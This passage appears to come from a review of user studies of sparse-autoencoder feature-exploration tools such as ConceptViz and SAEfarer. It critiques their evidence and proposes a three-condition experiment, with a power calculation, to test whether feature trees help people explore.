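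|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how consistent a feature's top five images are, from 1 to 5 | 908 features | 92 sets of images | 152 |
| Name a feature in one or two words | 908 features | 92 sets of images | 107 |
| Rate how related two features are, from 1 to 5 | 990 linked pairs | 110 unlinked pairs | 158 |

More than half of the features and pairs received one of the top two ratings, and over 80% of the ratings were 3 or higher. Participants' own names were also closer in meaning to the automatic names than to random names (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). This is a weak test, because a poor label can pass it. "Vehicle" would be a poor label for a sailboat feature, but it would be much closer than most random names to what people call a sailboat.

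In the two rating tasks, Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded anyone who rated a random item above 3, reasoning that they had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. No random item in the remaining data can therefore score above 3, so the random items are no longer a fair baseline. The rule may also exclude careful people. Suppose a careful worker has a 5% chance of rating each random pair above 3, perhaps because the images happen to look alike. After 20 random pairs, that worker has a 64% chance of being excluded.

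Participants judged whether the two features in each pair were related, not which was more general, so near-duplicates and siblings could score as well as a parent and child. The result is reasonable evidence that co-firing can identify related features, which is also necessary for building a dendrogram. However, participants never used the graph to look for anything.

In the *ConceptViz* study, 12 computer science students used the system to explore features. All had taken part in language model research, and three had experience in explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to find and check at least one feature on a subject of their choice. They then rated the system from 1 to 5.

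Participants gave the map of grouped features an average rating of 4.50 for helping them understand how features were distributed, and the other components scored between 4.42 and 4.58. One participant complained that the map did not separate relevant features clearly enough from irrelevant ones. The study did not compare the tool with another system, and the paper reports neither completion times nor how many people found a suitable feature. The high ratings for every component could reflect general goodwill towards a polished tool, so they can't show whether the groups helped.

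Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability. Each explored a news classifier for 30 minutes. The average score on a standard usability questionnaire was 79 out of 100, which counts as "good". Three of the five expressed interest in groups of related or co-firing features, including one who wanted groups that also correlate with the model's errors. Three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them. People who know the field therefore showed some demand for grouping, but equal demand for better search.

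### Four tasks that people might use a tree for

A tree could help with one kind of exploration and get in the way of another, so it is worth separating the tasks.

A tree with good names seems most promising for surveying a dictionary, where a person wants an accurate overall picture of its contents, because search results show only what someone thought to ask about. The evidence is a single use case for Concept Explorer and the 4.50 rating in *ConceptViz*, and neither shows whether people's picture of the dictionary was correct. A participant could feel well informed after reading ten names even if several of them covered mixed groups.

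Search is the natural way to find a known concept, and a tree has to improve on it. In one *ConceptViz* example, a user looking for plants went through regions about science and food before finding a plant feature in a region about the environment. That route would have been hard to guess from the regions' names, but the search had already highlighted the feature. A tree is more likely to help after the first hit, by showing related features that the search missed. For example, a search for "cooking" could easily have missed the members of GPT-2 Small's cooking group that had misleading explanations.

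Unexpected concepts are harder to find by search because there is no obvious query. Many *ConceptViz* participants reported discoveries they hadn't been looking for, but the study did not count these discoveries or check them against new inputs. Rankings can also produce surprises. Some SAEfarer users found features with high error rates where the classifier's confusion looked reasonable, and wondered whether the articles were mislabelled. They couldn't tell because the tool showed only short extracts. A fair test of a tree for this task would compare it with a ranked list or a random sample, as well as with search.

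The evidence that groups help is weakest for choosing which features to use to steer a model. *ConceptViz* lets users strengthen or weaken a feature and compare the resulting text, and participants rated this component 4.58. In the plant example, strengthening the feature produced more botanical vocabulary. But this tests one feature at a time and would work equally well on a feature found by search. Steering a whole branch could have unwanted effects. For example, steering the branch for "pool" might produce billiard tables when the user wanted swimming pools. Grandien and colleagues recommend first checking that the features and their relationships make sense, and only then checking whether parents and children fire consistently.

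### A study that could decide the matter

A useful experiment would give people the same four tasks under three conditions: search alone, search with a real tree, and search with a shuffled tree. The shuffled tree has the same shape but puts the features in random positions. Comparing the real tree with search alone measures the total benefit of adding the tree. Comparing it with the shuffled tree shows how much of that benefit comes from the clustering rather than from having folders to click through.

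The same procedure should name the branches of both trees, using the features each branch contains. If the shuffled tree kept the original names, participants would quickly notice that a folder called "medicine" contained features for punctuation. A fully random tree may still look suspicious, so a second version could shuffle features only within each top-level branch. This would keep the broad subjects intact and test whether the finer divisions help.

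All three conditions should also list each feature's nearest neighbours. Otherwise the tree might do better only because it shows similar features together, which a simple list can also do.

Each participant would work in all three conditions, with different dictionaries or different target concepts each time. There are six possible orders, and using them equally often would stop practice or fatigue from favouring one condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two conditions at the usual 5% level, a study needs roughly

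n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / δ)²

participants, where δ is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences between one person's results. For δ = 0.5, this gives 32 people. With two main comparisons, a stricter threshold raises it to 38, and 42 people would put seven in each order. A study with 12 participants, the size of the one for *ConceptViz*, could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 even with a single comparison.

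The researchers would also record the time to each answer and score the answers as follows:

| Task | What participants do | What counts as a find | What counts as a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answer questions about which subjects the dictionary covers | A correct answer | A confident wrong answer |
| Known concept | List every feature for a given concept | A feature on a list checked beforehand | A feature that doesn't respond to the concept |
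| Unexpected concept | Report and describe surprising features | A description that predicts firing on new inputs | A description that fails this test |
| Steering | Pick features and predict what changing them will do | A predicted change that occurs | A predicted change that doesn't occur |

False beliefs need their own score because a tree could make people both faster and more wrong. In another *ConceptViz* example, a user exploring superheroes found three other features that fired on superhero names, in groups labelled "technical", "medical" and "scientific". The user took the labels as a sign that these features were not about superheroes. *ConceptViz* reports a check of one of them, which had no clear meaning. If its group had been mislabelled, relying on the label would have led the user to dismiss a relevant feature.

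If people do equally well with the real and shuffled trees, and better with both than with search alone, the folders help but the clustering adds nothing. If people find more with the real tree than with either alternative, without forming more false beliefs, that would be good evidence for the dendrogram. The results may well differ between tasks, so the researchers should report each task separately.
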